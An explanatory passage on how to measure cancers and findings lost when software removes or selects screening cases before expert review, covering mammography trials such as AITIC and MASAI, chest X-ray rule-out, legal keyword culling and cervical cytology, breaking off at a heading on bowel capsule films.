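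In Yala's replay, PPV rose from 9.1% to 10.1%. Among women with a negative result, the number with cancer went from 18 in 24,643 to 19 in 24,833, so NPV fell very slightly and neither path was clearly better. NPV also changes little in screening, even when many cancers are missed. It was above 99.9% on both paths, and would have been 99.3% if the clinic had told every woman she was healthy.

The other alternative is expected utility, which gives each of the four possible outcomes a value and multiplies it by how often that outcome occurs:

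*U* = *U*<sub>TP</sub>*P*(TP) + *U*<sub>FP</sub>*P*(FP) + *U*<sub>TN</sub>*P*(TN) + *U*<sub>FN</sub>*P*(FN)

TP is a detected cancer, FP a false alarm, TN a correct negative and FN a missed cancer. For a comparison between two paths, the four values matter only through one ratio, the relative utility:

relative utility = (*U*<sub>TP</sub> − *U*<sub>FN</sub>) / (*U*<sub>TN</sub> − *U*<sub>FP</sub>)

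This is the number of false alarms that would be worth accepting to catch one more cancer. For American screening, Fan and colleagues set it at 162. They then give each path a score, which rises and falls with its expected utility:

score = sensitivity − [(1 − *p*) / (*p* × relative utility)] × false-alarm rate

With Yala's prevalence of 0.7%, the part in square brackets is (0.993 / 0.007) / 162, or about 0.876. Without the software, the score is 0.906 − 0.876 × 0.065 = 0.849. With it, the score is 0.901 − 0.876 × 0.058 = 0.850. Fan and colleagues used unrounded figures and got 0.850 and 0.851. They estimated a 72% probability that the path with the software was better, which is too low to claim an improvement.

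The software avoided 189 false alarms and lost one cancer, which the method counts as 162 false alarms. The net gain is therefore worth 27 false alarms in 26,540 exams. A second lost cancer would have made it a net loss. When the software excluded 20% of the exams instead of 19.3%, it did lose two cancers, and the score fell to 0.847. In practice the two paths tie, except that the software saves reading time, which the score leaves out.

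### Where the figure of 162 comes from

Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, inferred how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one cancer from how radiologists behaved in a large American trial. As radiologists call back women on weaker suspicion, each additional cancer they find comes with more false alarms than the last. At the threshold the radiologists used, finding one more cancer would have meant about 162 more false alarms. If that threshold was the best possible one, catching a cancer must be worth about 162 false alarms.

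Abbey and colleagues got estimates from 66 to 227, depending on factors such as how long they followed the women and which statistical model they fitted, and argued for 162 as the best choice. Yala's software is ahead by the equivalent of 123 false alarms if the value is 66, but behind by 38 if it is 227.

A more serious doubt is whether radiologists' thresholds are optimal. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) asked 21 Dutch radiologists to rate their suspicion on a sliding scale during their normal work, and used the ratings to predict the effect of other thresholds. If each radiologist flagged five more women per 1,000, they would find 0.14 more cancers, with about 35 false alarms for each extra cancer found. If they flagged five fewer, they would miss 0.27 more cancers and avoid about 18 false alarms for each cancer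 missed. By the same reasoning that produced 162, a detected cancer would be worth between 18 and 35 false alarms in the Netherlands.

The thresholds probably reflect local targets, training and habit as well as views of what a cancer is worth, since a detected cancer is unlikely to be worth at least four times as much in the United States as in the Netherlands. Radiologists in the Dutch programme used to call back about 1% of women, until a 2005 simulation led to advice to raise this to about 2%. A relative utility inferred from the old threshold would therefore have been based on one that the programme later judged too strict.

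Whether the software does better than normal screening in the Norwegian replay depends on the weight used. Fan and colleagues used a relative utility of 111, taken from the 2005 Dutch data at Norway's recall rate, and all three cut-offs came out worse than normal screening. With a weight of 35, the software does better at the 50% and 70% cut-offs, because it avoids about 40 false alarms for each cancer it loses.

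Bernstein and colleagues object to the method because relative utilities are hard to define or to justify, economically or ethically. One way around this is to report the weight at which the two paths would tie, and Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2009) proposed such a measure in *An equivalent relative utility metric for evaluating screening mammography*. The last column of the table gives this weight for the replays above. A reader who thinks finding one cancer is worth 100 false alarms can see that only Yala's software at its lower cut-off passes, and that this result rests on a single cancer.

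### Both paths for the same people

In a paired study, every case goes through both the old path and the new one, and in screening a positive result on either can lead to a call-back. If the new path misses a cancer that the old one catches, the woman still gets her biopsy, and the researchers can count an added miss. Unlike a replay, a paired study can use fresh readings by radiologists who know what the machine has done. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* describes one example, ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of about 55,000 women. The Spanish AITIC trial applied a paired design to rule-out.

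In such a study, some misses that appear to be added by the machine come from ordinary disagreement between radiologists. Larsen and colleagues note that in 23% of the cancers found by Norwegian screening, only one of the two radiologists had thought the exam suspicious. If different radiologists read for each path, many cancers will be found on only one path even if the machine has no effect. Researchers therefore need to compare the number of cancers found only by the old path with the number found only by the new one.

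For compressed or reconstructed images, the paired design usually takes the form of a reader study, in which the same readers judge both versions of each case, ideally weeks apart so that they have forgotten the first. Such studies can reveal the losses behind a net gain. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 800 assessments of throat disease and then reviewed each one with a card from an AI system. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%, a net gain of 56 correct assessments. Behind this were 99 that went from wrong to right and 43 that went from right to wrong. The clinicians had therefore lost about one in nine of the assessments they originally got right. (The card only added information, and the second look may itself have changed some answers, so the losses are not all due to the AI.)

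A paired study cannot show what happens to patients whose findings are missed only by the new path, because the old path still catches those findings. It may also make the new path look better or worse than it is if readers behave differently when they know that someone else is checking the same cases. Any cancer that both paths miss stays hidden until symptoms or a later test reveal it.

### Random assignment with follow-up

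In a randomised trial, each person goes through only one path, so the other path cannot catch what it misses. The researchers follow both groups to see what was missed. In screening, the main evidence is the number of interval cancers, as in MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography. This design measures the whole effect of a machine stage, including changes in how radiologists read. It also shows whether the missed cancers had grown more dangerous by the time doctors found them.

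The trial compares only totals, which limits what it can show. Each woman goes through only one path, so the trial cannot identify any particular cancer as an added miss, and new detections can cancel out new losses. Ordinary variation between groups can also hide small losses. Larsen's data had 1.7 interval cancers per 1,000 exams, so a trial with 50,000 women in each group would expect about 85 in each. Chance alone could easily make the two groups differ by 20 or more. At the 50% cut-off, the Norwegian software would have lost about seven detected cancers in a group of 50,000. Even if all seven appeared as interval cancers before the next screening round, the trial would be very unlikely to distinguish the increase from chance.

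A trial of this size could rule out a disastrous loss but could not show that there was no loss. In a replay, researchers can count the seven cancers, but they have to assume that radiologists read as they did before. Using both designs is therefore more useful than using either alone.

### Sampling the discarded cases

Once a rule-out stage is in use, nobody reads the excluded cases, and the organisation loses its normal way of noticing mistakes. It can recover some of this by sending a random sample of the discarded cases to experts. But a clean sample is less reassuring than it looks. If 3 in every 1,000 discarded cases had a finding, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. A result of zero in 1,000 therefore leaves open, at the usual 95% confidence level, a rate of up to about 3 per 1,000. In a pile of 20,000, that is 60 findings. (The general rule is to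 divide 3 by the size of the sample.)

If the software discarded 20,000 of 40,000 mammograms and 7 in 1,000 women had cancer, there would be 280 cancers in total. Finding no cancers in the sample of discarded mammograms would still be compatible with the software having discarded 60 of the 280, more than a fifth.

In the exams that Bernstein and colleagues studied, the software discarded 41,127 at the lower cut-off, 49 of them with cancer. A random sample of 1,000 discarded exams would have about a 30% chance of containing no cancers. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample would need about 2,500 exams. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off would help somewhat, because the 7,561 discarded exams with the highest scores contained 18 of the 49 cancers, twice the average rate. The other 31 were spread over the rest of the discarded exams.

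The result also depends on how the organisation checks the sample. Radiologists had caught only 30 of the 49 cancers when they first read these exams. An ordinary reading of the sample therefore estimates the number of added misses, while a long follow-up would also count cancers that no radiologist could have been expected to see.

### What a keyword search leaves out

Sampling works better in legal document review, because relevant documents are usually more common than cancers and a lawyer can judge one straight away. Lawyers often narrow a large collection with a keyword search, then use software to find the relevant documents in what remains. If they measure recall (sensitivity, in medical terms) only on the documents the search kept, the result can be correct for the software but leaves out any relevant documents the search removed.

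In *In re Biomet*, a US federal case about hip implants, the parties disputed the use of a keyword search before software review. Biomet, the manufacturer, started with 19.5 million documents. A keyword search reduced them to 3.9 million, and removing duplicates left about 2.5 million. Software trained on lawyers' decisions then searched these for relevant documents. The plaintiffs argued that the keyword search had spoiled the process and wanted Biomet to use the software on the full collection. In 2013 the judge refused, largely because of the cost.

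Biomet sampled the 15.6 million documents that the search rejected and estimated that between 0.55% and 1.33% of them were relevant. For the whole collection, the estimate was 1.37% to 2.47%. At the midpoints of these ranges, the search rejected about 147,000 of some 374,000 relevant documents, or roughly two in five, though the ranges are wide enough that the true share could be much lower or higher. If the software had then found 80% of the remaining relevant documents, Biomet could have reported a recall of 80%, even though the recall of the whole process would have been just under 50%. Replacing the software with a generative AI model would not change this calculation.

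A hospital could make the same mistake by measuring its radiologists only on the exams that the software passes to them. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, radiologists had caught 83% of all cancers without the software. At the higher cut-off, they had caught 90% of the cancers among the exams that the software passed to them, so the hospital would think that its screening had improved. But the software had discarded 223 of the 864 cancers, so the software and radiologists together caught only 67% of the total.

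## Removing whole cases before review

A replay can show which detected cancers a filter would drop, but not how radiologists would read the exams that remain. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports on AITIC, a Spanish trial in which radiologists read those exams afresh. The trial compared two strategies on the same 31,301 women, who attended routine screening in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every exam independently and without software. Under the AI strategy, a commercial program called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. Exams scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without being read, and two radiologists read the others with the program's help.

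### Cancers gained and lost in Córdoba

The program rated 19,917 exams as low-risk, which cut the number of readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. The number of cancers detected still rose from 198 to 228, or from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The table shows how much the cancers found by the two strategies overlapped, using counts from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

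| | Found by AI strategy | Missed by AI strategy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by standard reading | 174 | 24 | 198 |
| Missed by standard reading | 54 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 228 | unknown | unknown |

The AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed and missed 24 that standard reading found, which gives the net gain of 30. The program had rated 11 of those 24 as low-risk, so no radiologist read them under the AI strategy. Removing exams therefore added 11 misses, or 5.6% of the cancers that standard reading found. Radiologists read the other 13 exams with the program's help but did not call the women back. Some of these 13 misses are probably ordinary disagreement between readers, although the program's output may also have reassured a few radiologists.

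In a programme that used only the AI strategy, these 24 cancers would have gone unnoticed until symptoms appeared or the next screening two years later.

Removing exams cannot have produced the gain in detection. If radiologists had read the remaining 11,384 exams as they did under the standard strategy, they would have found 187 cancers, 5.6% fewer than before. The researchers had decided in advance to count a relative worsening of up to 5% as "no worse", so removal alone would have failed the test that the whole strategy passed. The extra cancers came from the exams that radiologists read with the program's help, and a hospital could use that help without removing the low-risk exams from review.

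ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an article by the company that makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with the program in the trial with 54 missed without it. That leaves out the 13 cancers that radiologists missed while using the program, so the full comparison is 24 against 54. The AI strategy still missed far fewer cancers, but this compares two whole strategies and doesn't show that leaving exams unread was harmless.

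The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The limit was again 5%. The whole interval lies above it, so the recall rate failed its test, and a larger trial would probably not have changed the result. A replay would have predicted a fall. Under the AI strategy, all the recalls came from the 11,384 exams that radiologists read, and about 15% of those women were recalled.

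The published rates imply about 222 more call-backs, of which 30 found a cancer and 192 were false alarms. That is between six and seven false alarms for each extra cancer found, well below 18, the lowest Dutch estimate of how many false alarms one detected cancer is worth. The AI strategy therefore has the higher expected utility, despite the failed test.

But this conclusion gives equal weight to all detected cancers. According to OncoDaily, the AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more carcinomas in situ, which are abnormal cells that have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue. Those percentages fit an increase from 158 to 174 invasive cancers and from 40 to 54 carcinomas in situ. Nearly half of the net gain was therefore in carcinomas in situ, some of which would never have harmed the patient.

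### Which cancers the program removed

Nine of the 11 cancers that the program removed were in tomosynthesis exams, which combine X-rays taken from several angles into images of thin slices of the breast. The other two were in ordinary digital mammograms. Tomosynthesis was used for 13,968 of the women and ordinary mammography for the other 17,333. Detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 with ordinary mammography, which accounts for about 28 of the 30 extra cancers. It was stable with tomosynthesis, where the net gain was about two cancers. Since the AI strategy lost at least nine tomosynthesis cancers, it must also have gained about 11 others.

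Assuming standard reading found cancer equally often with both kinds of image, the program removed about 2% of the detected cancers in ordinary mammograms and 10% of those in tomosynthesis exams. The Córdoba trial included so few cancers that this difference could be partly chance. The lower figure agrees with data from Norway. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location* reports that, with the same version of the program, only 26 of 949 screen-detected cancers (2.7%) scored 7 or lower. Another 43 scored 8 or 9, so a filter that also removed exams with those scores would drop 69 of these cancers instead of 26.

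According to ScreenPoint Medical, 91% of the 11 cancers that the program removed, which must be 10, had been detected by only one of the two standard readers. The share among Norwegian screen-detected cancers in general was 23%. The program thus tended to remove cancers that radiologists also found difficult, as in the Emory mammograms. A second pair of radiologists would probably have missed a few of the 11 as well.

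The same figures suggest that where only one radiologist reads each exam, removing the exams would cause about six added misses instead of 11. A reader chosen at random from each pair would have caught about half of the ten cancers that only one reader saw, plus the one that both saw.

Earlier simulations had suggested smaller losses. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes one that used different software. In that simulation, leaving the 60% of exams with the lowest scores unread would have missed no screen-detected cancers, and leaving 70% unread would have missed 0.3%. In Córdoba the loss was 5.6% with 63.6% of exams unread. Tomosynthesis may explain part of the gap, but a programme that had planned around the simulation would not have expected a loss this large.

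AITIC could not compare interval cancers between the strategies, because in a paired trial these are cancers that both strategies missed. Follow-up could still show how many of them were in exams the program had rated low-risk. These would not be additional misses, but their number would show how safe a negative result from the program is.

AITIC tested a use that regulators have not approved. ScreenPoint Medical states that Transpara is meant to aid physicians who are reading the exam, and that neither its FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers ruling out exams. The researchers want further safeguards before any programme leaves exams unread, and Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes them asking for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software. Radiologists normally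 notice a badly positioned breast or a blurred image while they read, so leaving an exam unread also removes that check.

Monitoring is also necessary because the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the version used in Córdoba. For interval cancers, the rates were almost identical, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The newer version may therefore remove fewer of the cancers that radiologists would have caught, but a hospital would have to test this at the cut-off it intends to use.

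### One reader instead of none

MASAI, the Swedish trial, used the same version of Transpara more cautiously. One radiologist read each exam that scored 1 to 9, and two read each exam that scored 10. Radiologists could see the program's marks on exams that scored 8 or more. A person still read every exam, so the trial tested removing a second reader rather than removing cases.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports outcomes for the 105,934 women after screening. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (about 82 women), and the control group, with standard double reading, had 1.76 (about 93). The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's test for "no worse", but the interval is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to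 a rise of nearly a fifth. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both.

The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation because MASAI measured it as the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, so screening found about 75 more cancers with AI. If all of these would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, the AI group should have had about 75 fewer interval cancers, but it had only about 11 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light at the next screening or later, and some perhaps never. The AI group's interval cancers did differ in a favourable direction,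 with fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89 in the control group) and fewer in the larger size categories (38 against 48).

MASAI reduced reading by 44%, which implies that close to nine in ten exams had a single reader. That reader can still catch a cancer that the program scores too low. In a study described in AuntMinnie's *AI can safely reduce breast imaging workload as third reader*, Transpara scored one of 53 screen-detected cancers a 4, and the single radiologist assigned to the low-scoring exams found it. No radiologist would have read that exam under the rule used in Córdoba.

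As a rough estimate from the Córdoba counts, a single reading of all 19,917 low-risk exams would have recovered about six of the 11 cancers in the removed exams, or one for roughly every 3,300 readings. It would also have reduced the workload saving from 63.6% to 32%. The number recovered may be lower if radiologists read less carefully when they know that an exam is low-risk.

MASAI cannot show whether dropping the second reader led to missed cancers, because each woman's exam was read only one way. Its researchers may be able to estimate this. Trial leader Kristina Lång told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team is running the same program on the control group's exams. That would show how many cancers two readers found among exams the program would have sent to one. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible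 on the original images.

GEMINI, the British study with the additional panel, also kept at least one human reader for each exam. The researchers ran the panel live and modelled other ways of using the software, for a total of 17 workflows. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that routine double reading found cancers in 106 of the 10,889 women studied. The live panel reviewed 1,345 flagged exams, called back 55 women and found 11 more cancers.

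In the modelled triage workflows, the software replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first. The version that saved the most work, 44%, missed one cancer that the second reader had found. Another version used a more sensitive cut-off and only let the software confirm the first reader's negative decisions. It saved 37% of the work and missed none. With none missed out of 106, the true miss rate could still be almost 3%.

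The study's main workflow combined this second version with the live panel. It increased detection by 10.4%, left the recall rate almost unchanged and reduced reading by up to 31%. The reduction in reading depends on the panel's size and falls to 19% with three members. The triage part is a replay, so it assumes the first reader would work the same way without a colleague. The study has no interval cancer data yet because British women return for screening only after three years.

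GEMINI also showed some practical limits of a machine stage. About one in ten of the exams the software received fell outside its approved use, so it did not read them, and a coding error kept another 4,992 women's images from reaching it. The published savings leave out both groups. If two readers read the exams outside the approved use, as usual, the 37% saving would shrink to about 33% of all the exams sent to the software.

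### What pooled results conceal

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with about a million exams. Detection with AI was 1.01 times detection with conventional reading (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07), and the recall ratio was 1.00. The studies used AI in ways that must push detection in different directions, so these averages don't show that AI makes no difference.

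Sossavi and colleagues also grouped the studies by how the software was used. The detection ratio was 0.98 where it replaced one of two readers, 1.02 for triage, and 1.31 where radiologists read every exam with the software's marks displayed. The last figure comes from only two studies and is very uncertain. The triage group is still mixed, because it includes both MASAI, in which no exam went unread, and schemes that removed exams from review altogether.

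Both schemes that only removed exams lost cancers, as expected. Yala's replay lost one of 173. In a simulation from Malmö, Sweden, Transpara removed roughly half of 14,772 exams, and detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 per 1,000, a loss of six of 127 cancers, or nearly 5%. The Malmö exams were tomosynthesis, read by the same version of Transpara as in Córdoba. The losses in Córdoba's tomosynthesis exams therefore look less like chance, even though the Malmö cut-off was much more cautious.

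Other triage schemes also let the software call women back without a radiologist's agreement, so they could detect extra cancers as well as miss some. Detection fell slightly in a Danish simulation of such a scheme and rose in a German one. Averaging these schemes with MASAI and the simple filters gives a ratio close to 1, which doesn't describe any of them.

One of the two studies with visible marks, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023), came from the Córdoba unit. It examined a year in which two radiologists read every exam with the program's support. Sossavi and colleagues report a detection rate of 9.0 per 1,000, against 5.8 in the comparison group, and a recall rate of 6.1%, against 5.4%. The two groups were screened in different periods, so other changes may explain part of the rise. Still,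 the result supports the interpretation that in AITIC the program's help found the extra cancers, and leaving exams unread only saved work.

The search by Sossavi and colleagues ended in January 2024, so they had only MASAI's interim results and nothing from AITIC. Ciurescu and colleagues searched to the end of 2025 and were more wary of pooling. They calculated a detection ratio of 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.55) for three prospective trials but advised against using it because each trial had given the software a different role. They kept non-randomised studies, such as the German programme evaluation PRAIM, in a separate group. A screening service considering a filter will learn more from AITIC and the Malmö simulation than from either pooled average.

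### Chest X-rays

Removing normal exams is harder when findings are common. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, studied chest X-rays of 1,961 adults from four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists, who did not see the software's results, judged 1,231 of the films "remarkable", meaning they showed something abnormal, and 730 unremarkable. The researchers then calculated how many films a commercial program could have cleared at several sensitivities. The table gives their counts for the unremarkable films. The counts for remarkable films are approximate and are calculated from the sensitivities.

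| Sensitivity | Specificity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 179 | 1 |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 344 | 12 |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 385 | 25 |

At a sensitivity of 98%, about one in 16 of the cleared films would have been abnormal. Lowering the sensitivity from 99% to 98% is also a poor tradeoff, because it clears 41 more unremarkable films along with about 12 more remarkable ones. The reduction in films to review is modest compared with mammography. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* puts it at 9.1%, 17.5% and 19.6% of all films at the three settings.

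Many abnormal findings on a chest X-ray need no treatment, so the researchers also compared how serious the misses were. The original hospital reports had missed 158 of the 1,231 remarkable films, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The researchers set the program to miss the same number, and a radiologist graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the program or the report.

| Severity of the miss | Program | Hospital reports |
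|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

A finding was critical if, for example, it would lead the radiologist to phone the referring doctor at once or state in the report that the patient needed follow-up imaging. The program missed almost twice as many of these as the radiologists' reports did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.01). In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that radiologists do better because they consider the patient's situation when they interpret a film, and the program does not. He concludes that a program that issues normal reports must be more sensitive than a radiologist. To miss as few critical findings as the reports did, the program needed a sensitivity of 95.4%, at which it missed about 57 films in all, roughly a third as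 many as the reports.

Even if the program and the radiologists missed equal numbers of critical findings, using the program as a filter could increase the total missed. Radiologists would still miss some critical findings in the films it passed on. If they read those films as before, the hospital would have its original 14 critical misses plus any that only the program made, for a total of 14 to 28. At higher sensitivities the maximum would be lower, but the total could not fall below 14.

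In one of RSNA's examples, a film of a 67-year-old woman showed a tumour that resembled a pleural plaque, a usually harmless thickening of the lining around the lung. The hospital radiologist had reported it and referred her for a CT scan, but the program would have cleared the film at the 98% setting. Another film, of a 64-year-old man, showed a catheter that may have entered the wrong vein. The program would have cleared this film too, but the radiologist had also missed the finding. Only the tumour would have been an added miss, and the program would not have cleared that film at the 99% setting.

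The Danish study was a retrospective test on 12 days of films, and its researchers asked for a prospective trial. Little prospective evidence has followed. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies, only two of them prospective, but still judged such systems ready for clinical practice. Much of their support comes from a Moscow study that Vasilev also led, in which software sorted 575,549 screening films and cleared 54.8%. The review lists 290 missed abnormal films and a sensitivity of 99.9%.

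The reported sensitivity is doubtful because it counts 260,348 of the Moscow films, or 45%, as abnormal, although the review itself reports that abnormalities usually appear in 1% to 20% of chest X-rays. The review also lists no false positives. The count probably includes every film that the software passed on to a radiologist, whether or not the patient had anything wrong. If 1% of the films were abnormal, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of about 95%. If 20% were abnormal, it would be 99.7%.

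Another study in the review covered about a million films in India, of which it counted only 3,033 as abnormal. The software cleared 99.8% of all the films, including 1,011 of the abnormal ones, so its sensitivity was 66.7%. About one cleared film in 1,000 was abnormal, almost the same proportion as in Moscow. A hospital told only that proportion could not have distinguished the two results.

### Reordering the queue

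In the second prospective study in the review, from a hospital in Singapore, software sorted 20,944 films into normal, non-urgent and urgent. It labelled 299 of 12,711 abnormal films as normal. If the hospital had used that label to issue reports, all 299 patients would have received a false negative result. If it used the label only to set the reading order, a radiologist would still read all of those films, but later.

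The length of the delay depends on the queue. Suppose 100 films are waiting, each takes three minutes to read, and the software puts 29 of them last, about the same share as in Singapore. Those 29 films wait four and a quarter hours on average, compared with two and a half hours for a typical film read in order of arrival. An abnormal film that the software mislabels is therefore read about an hour and three quarters later on average.

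In a busy department the delay can be much longer, because new films keep arriving and those marked urgent go to the front of the queue. The department can limit the delay by moving up any film that has waited too long. But reordering saves no reading time, so it does little for a hospital that wants to remove exams because it has too few radiologists.

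## Choosing which parts of a case the expert sees

When a machine selects parts of a case, an expert still signs off every patient's result but looks first, or only, at those parts. This seems safer than rule-out, although findings can be missed because the expert may see only a small fraction of the material. If that fraction looks normal, nobody may ever look at the rest.

A finding can get lost in two ways. The machine may fail to pick any part that shows it, or it may pick the right part and the expert may judge it wrongly without its surroundings. A slightly dark cell can look harmless on its own, for instance, but suspicious next to paler neighbours. (Language models that summarise a patient's record can cause both kinds of loss with text.)

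Software is most likely to leave out brief or small findings. Suppose it has a 50% chance of picking any one frame of a film that shows a bleeding spot. If the spot appears in five frames and the errors are independent, the software has a 97% chance of picking at least one of them, compared with 50% if the spot appears in only one frame. In practice, repetition helps less than this because neighbouring frames look alike, so the software often makes the same error on each.

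### Fields on a cervical slide

In cervical screening, a cytoscreener, who is trained to spot abnormal cells, examines a slide of cells from the cervix under a microscope. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested machine selection on slides from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester. It used two commercial systems, one that picks 22 fields of view on each slide and one that picks ten. The screener examines the whole slide if any of these fields looks abnormal, and otherwise records a negative result.

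The researchers randomly assigned 48,271 slides to both a machine-guided reading and an ordinary reading of the whole slide. The other slides had only the ordinary reading, so staff doing the ordinary reading could not tell which slides the machine had already scanned. Doctors acted on the worse of the two results. They examined women with a serious abnormality on either reading, and most women who had a minor abnormality and also tested positive for human papillomavirus, the virus behind nearly all cervical cancer. The main outcome was CIN2 or worse, meaning precancer serious enough to treat, and it included a few cancers.

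| | Found by whole-slide reading | Missed by whole-slide reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by machine-guided reading | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Missed by machine-guided reading | 83 | 16 | 99 |
| Total | 660 | 47 | 707 |

The machine-guided reading found 608 precancers and the ordinary reading found 660, a relative sensitivity of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). Its relative specificity was 1.006, reflecting 260 fewer false alarms, or five for each precancer in the net loss. Kitchener and colleagues thought this was a bad trade-off and advised against introducing the systems, even though screeners could read 60% to 80% more slides a day with them. Both readings missed 16 precancers that were found in other ways, and probably missed more, so the trial cannot establish the true sensitivity of either reading.

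Two pathologists and the trial's laboratory co-ordinator later reviewed 61 of the 83 precancers that only the whole-slide reading had found. In 46 cases they saw abnormal cells in the selected fields, so the staff had misjudged cells that the machine had shown them. In the other 15 they concluded that the machine had not shown any abnormal cells. Kitchener and colleagues therefore attributed most of the misses to interpretation. They also cited an earlier study in which 31 of 37 missed slides had abnormal cells in the fields.

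That may understate how much the machines contributed to the loss. Every slide under review, including ten added as controls, came from a woman with precancer, and reviewers who expect abnormal cells are more likely to see them. Staff also misjudge cells when they have the whole slide, and ordinary reading missed 31 precancers. If the 61 reviewed cases are typical, the machines failed to show about 20 of the 83 precancers and staff misjudged about 63. Subtracting 31 for ordinary misjudgement leaves 32. On this rough estimate, poor selection caused about two-fifths of the net loss of 52, and the extra difficulty of judging selected fields caused the rest.

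Some of that difficulty comes from not seeing a cell's surroundings. The reviewers looked for an explanation for 39 of the misjudged slides, and in seven of them the abnormal cells lay at the edge of a field. A screener who moves across a whole slide overlaps successive views, so a cell at the edge of one view is nearer the middle of the next. The screener can also compare a doubtful cell with others on the slide. Some of the other misjudged slides had very few cells or dark, crowded clumps, and in nine the reviewers found no reason for the mistake.

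One of the two systems could also rule out slides. It marked 22% of them as needing no further review, including slides from ten of the 321 precancers, or 3.1%. In routine screening samples, it ruled out two of 222 precancers. Leaving about a fifth of the slides unread would therefore have lost a smaller share of precancers than the 8% lost with machine-guided reading, probably because the system ruled out only the slides it rated least suspicious.

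Kitchener and colleagues describe a more favourable result from a Scottish trial that randomly assigned about 110,000 samples to ordinary reading or the 22-field system. The two groups had similar rates of serious abnormalities, 1.38% and 1.45%. But the researchers counted abnormal-looking slides, not confirmed precancers, and no slide had both readings, so a modest drop in detection would have been hard to see.

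### Galleries of selected cells

A successor to the 22-field system, the Genius Digital Diagnostics System, received FDA clearance in 2024. It photographs the whole slide and displays a gallery of small images of the cells that its software selects as most relevant. *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening* (Cantley, Jing and colleagues, 2024) describes a gallery of 30 images, which the reader can expand to 60, shown on screen beside the whole slide.

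Cantley and colleagues compared the system with an ordinary microscope on 319 slides. Of the 155 samples with an abnormal original result, staff called 40 negative with the gallery and 48 with the microscope. Of the 33 with high-grade changes, the ones most likely to be precancer, they called three negative with the gallery and four with the microscope. The researchers made new slides from leftover fluid, and some may have held few or no abnormal cells, which may partly explain why there were so many misses. Reading took an average of 3.2 minutes with the gallery and 5.9 with the microscope.

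*Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025) compared the gallery with the older 22 fields on 1,500 consecutive cases at a large American laboratory. The average review time fell from 138 seconds with the fields to 70 with the gallery. Staff recognised 74 of the 87 abnormal cases using the gallery and 66 using the fields, a difference that could be due to chance. They agreed with 92.0% of the original negative results using the gallery, compared with 96.1% using the fields.

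The reference standard makes that last comparison hard to interpret. The laboratory's normal work used the 22-field system, so the original results presumably came from it. If a precancer lay outside the 22 fields, the case would count as a true negative, and a reader who spotted the precancer in the gallery would appear to have raised a false alarm. Only four of the 1,500 cases had definite high-grade changes, so the study also provides little evidence about serious lesions. Employees of the manufacturer co-wrote both studies and, unlike MAVARIC, neither study used biopsies as its reference standard.

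A much larger study, *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, covers 0.7 million women and reports higher sensitivity for precancer with AI assistance than with manual reading. Cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that the software classed as normal, but this is weak evidence that it rarely misses disease, because most women are healthy. The researchers propose using the software to exclude normal slides, so their results are more relevant to rule-out than to galleries.

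### Frames from a film of the bowel

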